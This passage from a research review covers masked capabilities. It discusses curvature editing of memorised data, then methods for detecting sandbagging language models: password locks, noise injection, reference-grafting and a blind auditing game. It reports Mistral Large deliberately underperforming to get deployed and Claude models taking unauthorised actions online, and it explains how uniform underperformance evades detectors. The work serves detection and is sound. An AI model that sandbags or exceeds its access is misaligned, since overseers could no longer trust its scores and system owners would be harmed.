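3. Compute *C_ij* = *u_i*ᵀ*Wv_j*, which is how strongly *W* turns input pattern *v_j* into output pattern *u_i*.
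4. Give each pair the curvature mass λ_i μ_j. Keep the pairs with the most mass until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total.
5. Set the other coefficients to zero and rebuild the matrix:

*W*′ = Σ *C_ij* *u_i v_j*ᵀ, summed over the pairs kept.

The two-pathway example shows how this can unmask an answer. Suppose a matrix has two inputs, a general feature that is active on every example and a fingerprint that appears only in one memorised example out of 100. The eigenvalues of *A* are then about 1 and 0.01. The outputs are the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the eigenvalues of *G* are 2 and 1. For simplicity, assume that each eigenvector lines up with a single input or output.

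| Connection | Coefficient | Curvature mass |
|---|---|---|
| General feature to right answer | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| General feature to wrong answer | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Fingerprint to right answer | 0 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Fingerprint to wrong answer | 4 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The total mass is 3.03. Keeping 75% of it requires at least 2.27, so the edit keeps the first two connections and deletes the others. On the memorised example, the logits change from 3 and 4 to 3 and 0, and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.27 to 0.95. The edit deletes the largest coefficient in the matrix because it ranks connections by how much they matter on average, not by their size.

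### Mislabelled images get their true labels back

For the image experiment, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet photographs, 10% of which they had given random labels. They edited the MLPs in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. They compared this with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components ordered by size and needs no data.

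| | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to mislabelled images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This is strong evidence of masked answers, because the edit only deletes parts of matrices and the network's own output layer still produces the label. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by comparing results, which may make the figures slightly optimistic. But choosing two layers and a threshold can't supply the knowledge needed to recognise which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows. Earlier attempts to recover true labels, which used a probe or replaced the last layer's weights, supplied more information from outside the network.

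After the edit, the network recognised the mislabelled images almost as well as images it had never seen. Its accuracy on new images also improved, which shows that the memorised labels had interfered with recognising those too. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit closed about 46% of the gap between that network and the unedited one. The remaining gap may be due to features that the network never learned, or to damage from the edit.

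Stronger weight decay during training usually sharpened the division between general and memorising directions, with a large change around the standard setting. A model trained with less weight decay might therefore be harder to edit this way.

### How far the result extends

Bernstein and colleagues reproduced part of this result using exact curvature instead of K-FAC. When they kept only the sharpest directions in one layer, the share of mislabelled images given their true labels again rose to well above chance. In one late layer, memorised and correct answers separated clearly only when the researchers computed curvature from correctly labelled images alone, which an evaluator who doesn't know which labels are wrong cannot do. The separation broke down when they edited all the layers together using the full training set.

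The best layer to edit also varied. In another network, which had memorised 500 images of random noise, keeping about 45 directions in the first layer left accuracy on real photographs near its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. Keeping any number of directions in the last layer failed to remove the memorised images while preserving accuracy on photographs. Merullo and colleagues had found the last layer of their vision transformer among the best to edit, so a layer that works well in one kind of network may not in another.

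Bernstein and colleagues also applied the method to in-context learning. They trained small transformers on prompts containing pairs of inputs *x* and answers *y* = *w* · *x*, where the network had to infer the hidden vector *w* from the examples. When the training data contained only a few different vectors, the transformers first learned to handle new vectors, then lost much of this ability as they memorised the training ones.

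Keeping only the sharpest directions in the second layer's MLP improved performance on new vectors and worsened it on memorised ones. The edit closed roughly half the gap to the network's best performance earlier in training, so about half the lost ability had been masked. Training may have dismantled the other half, as it did in the two-layer networks whose first-layer heads took on a new function, or the edit may have been too crude to recover it. The same edit to the attention heads or the other MLPs harmed performance on both new and memorised vectors.

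A simple linear model explains when deletion should help. Suppose that *n* examples each have *r* informative features and *d* random "barcode" features, which say nothing about the right answer but happen to line up with some of the wrong labels. Fitting all the features makes the model memorise part of the label noise. Deleting the barcode features' weights afterwards reduces the average squared error on new examples by

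σ² · *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With *r* = 10 and *d* = 40, the reduction is 0.82σ² for 100 examples but only 0.04σ² for 1,000, because a larger dataset leaves fewer chance patterns to memorise.

This formula assumes that the useful features stand clearly apart from the barcodes. If each barcode feature has a variance of 1, an informative feature stands apart only if its variance is above

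1 + √(*d* / (*n* − *r*)),

which is 1.67 with 100 examples. Below that, the useful directions mix with the random ones, and no cut by curvature can remove one without losing some of the other.

### What the edit does to a language model

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights and public training text. They collected passages from which the model could reproduce 48 tokens exactly when given the preceding 64. They used half of the passages to choose the edit's settings and the other half to test the edit. They also tested it on famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings.

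They compared the curvature edit with SVD and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to remove. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It equals *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| | Before editing | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
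| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit and SVD suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet did, so they evidently removed something that many memories share. But SVD did nearly as well as the curvature edit without using any data, so the language results are weaker evidence for the curvature theory than the vision results are.

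Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could already reason logically before the edit, and it kept most of that ability afterwards. This shows that its logical reasoning depends little on the deleted directions, but doesn't show that memorised text had been masking it. The edited model improved on a few tasks, which is weak evidence of masking. On 27 difficult tasks, most of them about reasoning, it did better on five, the same on four and worse on 18, and its average score fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The largest gain, from 76.4% to 81.2%, was on logical expressions built from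 "true" and "false".

One of the improved answers shows why a higher score may not mean better reasoning. The question was whether "False or not (True) and False" is true or false, and the right answer is false. Both versions of the model wrongly worked out "False or not (True)" as true. The original then joined this to the last "False" with "or" and got true. The edited model correctly joined them with "and", so it reached the right answer despite the first mistake.

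The vision model had learned two answers to the same image, so deleting one exposed the other. A language model that can recite a speech usually won't recite it while solving a logic puzzle. The edit would show masking in the language model only if it corrected answers that memorised text had made wrong, and these benchmarks were not designed to contain many such questions.

### Specialised machinery that the model needs

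The edit damaged arithmetic in particular. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, whereas it fell only to 61.0% with BalancedSubnet, which raised perplexity slightly more. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at 26%. On one word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

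The model may have memorised common sums as it memorised quotations, or it may have a general method of adding that it uses on only a small part of its text. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier research for both possibilities, including evidence that some language models add using trigonometry, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. Those small networks were trained only on sums, so the trigonometric circuit affected the loss on every example. In a language model, the same circuit would be unused on most text, so it could have low average curvature even if it were general.

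Facts show a similar pattern. The edited model's accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company. If the fingerprint in the worked example had been a rarely mentioned company, and the coefficient of 4 had supported the correct name of its chief executive, the edit would still have deleted that coefficient, because curvature measures how widely a model uses a direction, not whether the answers it supports are right.

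Computing curvature from text that contains many more sums could help to distinguish the two explanations for arithmetic. If the model has one shared method of adding, the directions it uses should move up the ranking, and the edit should no longer remove them. If it has memorised each sum separately, most of those directions should stay flat even when curvature is averaged over the new text. Ikram and colleagues similarly choose a reference set of examples to represent the abilities they want to protect. Their edits reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average across tests that included GSM8K, but they adjusted the weights along flat directions, whereas Merullo and colleagues deleted whole components.

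### Choosing where to cut

The curvature calculation needs no labels, but Merullo and colleagues needed known memorised passages to decide where to apply it. They tried keeping 60% to 90% of the curvature mass in different sets of up to three of the model's 32 layers, and checked how much recitation remained. The final edit kept 60% in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

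Recitation of the quotations also fell, which shows that these settings work on passages other than those used to choose them. An evaluator looking for a masked ability faces a harder problem, because settings that suppress recitation may not expose the ability. Choosing settings by the model's score on that ability would require correct answers to score the model against.

### A small trigger and diffuse storage

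An edited model that no longer recites a passage may have lost the text itself or only the mechanism that starts the recitation. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for that mechanism in GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model that had memorised thousands of passages from Wikipedia. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting, which gave them prompts one token away from a memorised continuation. For example, adding a full stop after "is a South Korean fencer" led the model into the memorised text, but without it the model predicted "who" and wrote something new.

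They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the connections that mattered for two tasks: choosing the token that starts a recitation, and continuing once that token was in place. A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model, reproduced 95% of the effect on the first task. For the second, 14 connections were enough. Random sets of connections had almost no effect.

The larger circuit also controlled whether the model continued a recitation. When Lasy and colleagues patched it with values from prompts that had left the memorised path, the model's accuracy at predicting the next memorised token fell from 97% to about 12%. The 14 connections worked less well for starting a recitation, reproducing only 41% of the effect. Blocking recitation also transferred well to computer code and web pages, but inducing it did not.

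Earlier research had found memorised passages hard to disrupt, even when experimenters targeted the weights most involved in them. Lasy and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a small mechanism triggers recitation, while the text itself is spread across the model. Both circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matched prompts. In the continuation task, the matched prompts differed only in their last token, so the 14 connections may simply carry that token's identity to the output.

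Two other findings fit diffuse storage better than a small trigger. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, describes experiments in which over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on general language-modelling components. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared the probability a model gave each token with the probability from a model that had seen less of the same text. The 10% of tokens where the first model had the largest advantage accounted for 30% to 89% of its total advantage. In their example of a memorised telephone number, the advantage lies in the digits, which are the stored content rather than a trigger for it.

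Stopping a model from reciting a passage does not necessarily remove the passage from its weights. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) suppressed 634 memorised passages in an earlier OLMo model, one at a time, by rewriting what selected neurons add to the residual stream so that the neurons would push against the memorised token. In one example, the model still recited the passage when a neuron was set to zero, but stopped when the neuron's output was rewritten. The edited neurons may be counteracting text that is still stored. When the researchers generated 21 continuations of each prompt by several methods, at least one was close to the original text for 24.45% of the passages.

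Merullo and colleagues measured recitation by taking the model's most likely token at every step, which gives hidden text fewer chances to appear. In a separate stress test, they changed the position of the prompts within the passages, and the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

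## Language models built to hide a known capability

Some researchers deliberately hide a capability in a language model to test detection methods. They know how well the model can perform, so they can score a method by how much of that performance it brings out. If they also test ordinary models, they can count false alarms. When nobody knows beforehand whether a model has a hidden capability, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. This was true of the language model that Merullo and colleagues edited, in which memorised text might or might not have been masking reasoning ability.

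Most of this work concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs below its capability on an evaluation, either strategically or because someone trained it to. A developer who trusted the low score might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

The usual measure of success is the recovered gap:

*R* = (accuracy with the method − suppressed accuracy) / (full accuracy − suppressed accuracy).

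If a model scores 10% when it hides its ability and 90% when it doesn't, a method that raises the score to 70% has recovered 60 of the 80 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. A value above 100% means the method raised the score above what was taken to be the model's full performance.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One of them, based on a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model, could write good code, but without the password it wrote poor solutions like those of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

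They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without itself providing it. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable under this definition, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A password contains no information about programming, so a model that writes good code when given one can program.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the models without the password to try to recover the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. A model can't learn to program from one worked solution, so this is strong evidence that the models already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information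 and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their full performance, however many examples they saw. Evaluators could therefore underestimate a model that is more skilled than the experts providing the demonstrations.

Unlocking a model in one subject also unlocked it in others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had given each subject its own password. When they had no good demonstrations but could check answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

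A trained lock may not resemble masking that arises in ordinary training. A lock can follow one simple rule, such as checking for a password, whereas natural masking may depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. They tested part of this concern with small transformers that applied chains of simple functions to numbers. Transformers locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked later by fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on artificial locks could therefore still miss a capability masked by a shortcut or a memorised answer, although failure on them would make a method unpromising.

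### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover hidden capabilities from password-locked models. It also introduced models whose capabilities are harder to recover, made by adding circuit-breaking to a password lock. Circuit-breaking is further training that pushes a model's activations away from their original values. In these models, the training changes activations this way only when the password is missing, so they still perform normally with it.

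*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in Hofstätter and colleagues' benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later reported a less clear ranking with the benchmark's two kinds of lock. The table gives accuracy for two versions of a Mistral model, one base and one trained to follow instructions.

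| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
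| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method worked best on all four models. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on both password-locked models, possibly because it had too few demonstrations. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points on the first model. An evaluator who ran a single method once could easily have missed most of the hidden performance.

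To choose the heads in the last row, Niyigaba and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of attention heads varied together across questions. They selected the heads that had lost the most connections to their usual group in a model's sandbagged answers compared with its honest ones. They first tested this selection on four larger models that had only been told to underperform. Setting the selected heads to zero at the prompt's last token raised accuracy more than the average control ablation did, for every model and every way of grouping the heads. The controls included random heads from the same layers and random heads with equally many connections. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

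This is good evidence that the selected heads help suppress answers. The results in the table are less direct evidence because, to get them, Niyigaba and colleagues also trained new adjustments to the heads on correct demonstrations.

### Why damage can raise a score

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposes a test that needs no demonstrations. The test adds small random numbers to many of a model's weights, measures accuracy, and repeats this with increasing amounts of noise. Noise should rarely improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. In a sandbagging model, noise may break the mechanism that suppresses the right answers before it breaks the ability to find them.

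This could happen because the suppressing mechanism is more fragile. Fine-tuning often adds such a mechanism late and changes the model only slightly, whereas the ability itself comes from much longer training and may have backup components. Suppose that a certain amount of noise has a 30% chance of breaking the suppressor and an independent 10% chance of breaking the ability. A noisy copy of the model then reveals the ability with probability

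0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27.

With five independent copies, the chance that at least one reveals the hidden capability is 1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 79%. If the probabilities were swapped, making the suppressor harder to disrupt than the capability, each copy would reveal the capability with probability 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the chance that at least one of five did so would be only 30%.

Tice and colleagues tested noisy copies of the model at 100 noise levels, using five sets of random numbers for each level. They then divided the best accuracy of any noisy copy by the original model's accuracy.

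| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Improvement ratio when sandbagging | Improvement ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | instruction | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (AI2) | instruction | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B, word problems (GSM8K) | password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
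| Mistral Large, word problems (GSM8K) | developer's note | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The ratio exaggerates some of the recoveries. If a model deliberately scores 5% on four-choice questions and noise makes it guess at random, its accuracy rises to 25% and its ratio is 5, even though the noise has revealed no correct reasoning. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if its original accuracy was below 10%, so guessing may account for some of the increase. A score that far below chance is suspicious in itself, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them so consistently. Guessing is much less of a problem on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

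The last row is the closest to natural sandbagging. Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but while looking through files it found a note saying its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It got some problems wrong on purpose and gave the note as its reason. With the right noise, its accuracy on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100%, and it stopped mentioning the note.

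A simple classifier that used only the improvement ratio distinguished sandbagging from normal models with 96.2% accuracy, even on models it was not trained on. But most of the sandbagging models in the study had only been instructed to underperform. When Le and colleagues applied noise to eleven password-locked models, it recovered just 0–3% of the gap. A lack of improvement under noise is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden capability.

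### Setting a coordinate instead of adding to it

Le and colleagues re-examined the conclusion that steering fails. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the activation to a chosen position along a direction, whereas ordinary steering shifts it by a fixed amount.

First, they recorded a locked model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password. At each layer, the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v*. The position of an activation *h* along this direction is the single number *h* · *v*. They then ran the model without the password and replaced *h* with

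*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*.

The second term removes the activation's current position along *v*, and the third replaces it with *t*\*, the average position when the password is present. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Le and colleagues tried positions in between and found that accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way, and then levelled off. The lock therefore behaves like a gate with a threshold near

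−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31.

| Operation | Position afterwards | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | no |
| Setting the position to zero | 0 | no |
| Adding 40 | 12 | no |
| Reference-grafting | 68 | yes |

This explains why removing a direction or adding to it often fails even when the direction is correct. Adding 96 would take the average activation to 68, but activations differ between questions, so some would fall short of 68 and others would exceed it. Grafting sets every activation to 68. The threshold may also explain why noise fails, since small random changes are unlikely to move the activation that far in one particular direction.

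For each model, Le and colleagues grafted at the five layers that brought its output probabilities closest to those it gave with the password. They did not need the correct answers to choose these layers. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each method recovered on new multiple-choice science questions, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting to zero | Noise | Random direction |
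|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 101 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Setting the position to zero worked only when zero was past the threshold or close to it. On two of the Elicitation Game's password-locked models, grafting recovered 99% and 94%, but on a third it recovered only 44%.

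Grafting is unlikely to have supplied the answers. It inserts the same number at a given layer for every question, so it can't indicate B for one question and D for another. It also works across subjects. A direction from school science questions recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous biology, and vice versa.

The choice of layers mattered. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, grafting at five well-chosen layers recovered 100% of the gap, grafting at five random layers recovered 74%, and grafting at every layer in the range recovered only 45%. Grafting at too many layers apparently damaged the computation it was meant to restore.

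### Where in the model a single graft works

In a companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) propose that depth matters because early layers write a signal to sandbag along the direction *v*, and a later layer reads the signal and selects an answer. In their account, if a graft comes too early, later layers write the signal again. If it comes too late, the model has already selected a wrong answer and stored it elsewhere in the residual stream.

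In three models that sandbagged because of an instruction, a password lock or reinforcement learning, a graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The layer that wrote the strongest signal was a good predictor of the best layer to graft, with a correlation of 0.84.

The prediction is only approximate. In one Llama model, the signal was strongest at layer 15 and the answer settled near layer 22, but grafts worked from layer 11 to layer 19. In a Qwen model, layers kept writing the signal after the answer had begun to form. A single graft in that model recovered 44% of the gap, five recovered 76%, and grafting throughout the range recovered 95%.

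### What reference-grafting needs

Reference-grafting needs paired examples of the model performing fully and performing badly. Two to five pairs can be enough, but Le and colleagues used the password to get theirs, and anyone with the password can unlock the model directly. When the researchers estimated the direction without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap. The subject of the examples matters less, so an evaluator could collect them on harmless questions and apply the result to dangerous ones.

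The examples must also come from the same kind of suppression. A direction from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden capability in a password-locked model, and transfer the other way was weak and unreliable. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. An evaluator therefore can't tell a model to sandbag, measure the resulting direction and expect it to undo a lock that someone else trained into the model.

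Nearly all the strongest results come from multiple-choice questions. Grafting also recovered 92–105% of the gap in three coding models, but only 39% in a general model, whose performance with the password also fell. Another experiment used models that had learned through reinforcement learning to sandbag in free-form answers. In three of the four usable runs, no graft recovered the ability without making the text less fluent.

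Grafting failed almost completely on circuit-broken models. In Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, it slightly lowered accuracy, recovering −11% of the gap, whereas it had recovered 99% before circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The models still had the ability, since they performed almost normally when given the password. Tan and colleagues explain that circuit-breaking changes the activations again at every layer in a wide band, so no single edit can undo it.

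A score based on answer letters can greatly overstate how much usable ability has returned to a model. When Le and colleagues compared only the logits of the answer letters, grafting recovered 89% of the gap in one of the Elicitation Game's circuit-broken models. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when only coherent correct answers were counted.

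Tan and colleagues did unlock their circuit-broken models by another method. They stored the keys and values that attention heads compute for the password and inserted them at every layer while the model answered a prompt without it. This recovered 100% of the gap, but that is mathematically guaranteed, because the model computes exactly what it would if the password were in the prompt. Keys and values from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well, which is more informative because it means an evaluator might not need the exact password. The evaluator would still have to guess roughly what kind of text unlocks the model.

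### An audit without the answers

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran a more realistic test in which the auditors did not know (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team built five models to resist detection. Two of them hid abilities behind a password, and a blue team tried to identify those two.

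In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models. It could compare the models with a small Llama model it knew to be harmless. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
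| Cedar | sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly judged one of the five models after the first phase and two after the second. In the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was safe to deploy. It was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew computed the same outputs as the harmless reference model. The team may have overstated its confidence, since the rules required at least 90% confidence in each sandbagger to win.

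Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, some of them only after the game.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | missed Cedar and raised false alarms about benign models |
| Prompting for better performance | often helped benign models as much as sandbagging ones |
| Having the model write the user's messages | did not make sandbagging models incriminate themselves |
| Probes for deception | gave high scores for Cedar, but also false alarms |
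| Probes for sandbagging | about as useful as the deception probes |
| Noise | produced small and inconsistent improvements |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features | found some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have helped |
| Training on the tested task | restored full performance in both sandbagging models |
| Training on a different task | worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
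| Training the model not to refuse requests | brought no improvement |

The noise results were much weaker than those of Tice and colleagues. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of around 2 for models that were merely instructed to sandbag.

Training on the tested task was the most successful method. The blue team took one transcript in which Claude, a stronger model, solved a problem that the tested model had struggled with, and trained the tested model on it many times. The team kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. After this training, Cedar always did better than it had with its password, which convinced the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hidden ability to solve cybersecurity puzzles. When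 Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

Oak's password had raised its score by only 13 points, so training added more than the lock had been hiding. Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it, and the harmless reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves that training had shown them. Keeping the best-scoring version also makes every model's improvement look somewhat larger.

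An improvement after training therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct demonstrations of the tested task. They also warn that this training might work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on password-locked ones.

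### False alarms and missed cases

Taylor and colleagues had only five models in their main game, too few to estimate error rates reliably. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives error rates for a method that looks for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. These rates come from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so they may differ for tests of knowledge or skill. The threshold was set to flag 10% of 171 genuine models.

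| Kind of underperformance | Cases detected |
|---|---|
| On targeted questions | 28 of 31 |
| Only after a trigger | 29 of 30 |
| Uniform across the test | 11 of 31 |

The method often missed models that underperformed uniformly, probably because their results look much like those of a weaker model. A model that underperforms this way could avoid detection without making any single suspicious mistake.

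Asking a model directly whether it is hiding a capability is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had a password lock. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three other models did not falsely confess on any.

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 18 sandbagging models and 98 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of the flagged models will be sandbagging.

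## Dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers of the most advanced models test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or cause other serious harm. The results of these dangerous-capability evaluations help them decide whether to release the model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs. Developers have to interpret low scores without already knowing what the model can do.

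In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has weaker ones, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use it. Anthropic also decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed the threshold.

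A masked capability can lead a developer to the wrong decision. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test, and a model that could score 75% gets only 45% because of a shortcut. The developer would release it without those safeguards, and users might later find a prompt that avoids the shortcut. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative and also warns of false positives, in which evaluators overestimate a dangerous capability.

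### Bringing out full performance

A model that refuses a question gets no credit for it, even if it knows the answer. To avoid this, evaluators can use a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They can also switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Without these steps, a test measures the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions of Fable and Mythos states that Fable's safeguards prevent it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so its scores on such tasks would be a poor measure of what the underlying model can do.

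Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests that ran Claude models without cyber safeguards for this reason. The UK AI Security Institute also gave one of them, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. In three other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Evaluators who remove safeguards to measure an ability therefore need to contain the model more carefully.

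Many dangerous tasks also require tools. An agent scaffold is software that lets a model run programs, look things up and work through a task in many steps. A good scaffold may need to let the model work differently from a person. For example, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* reports that AI agents on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

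Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. In the biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, expert teams worked on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

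Anthropic found several reasons for the weaknesses in these trials. The teams had operational problems that came partly from the products and tools around the model, and better software might fix them. The model also overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. It may lack scientific judgement, or a habit of citing familiar papers may mask better judgement. The quoted results are consistent with both explanations.

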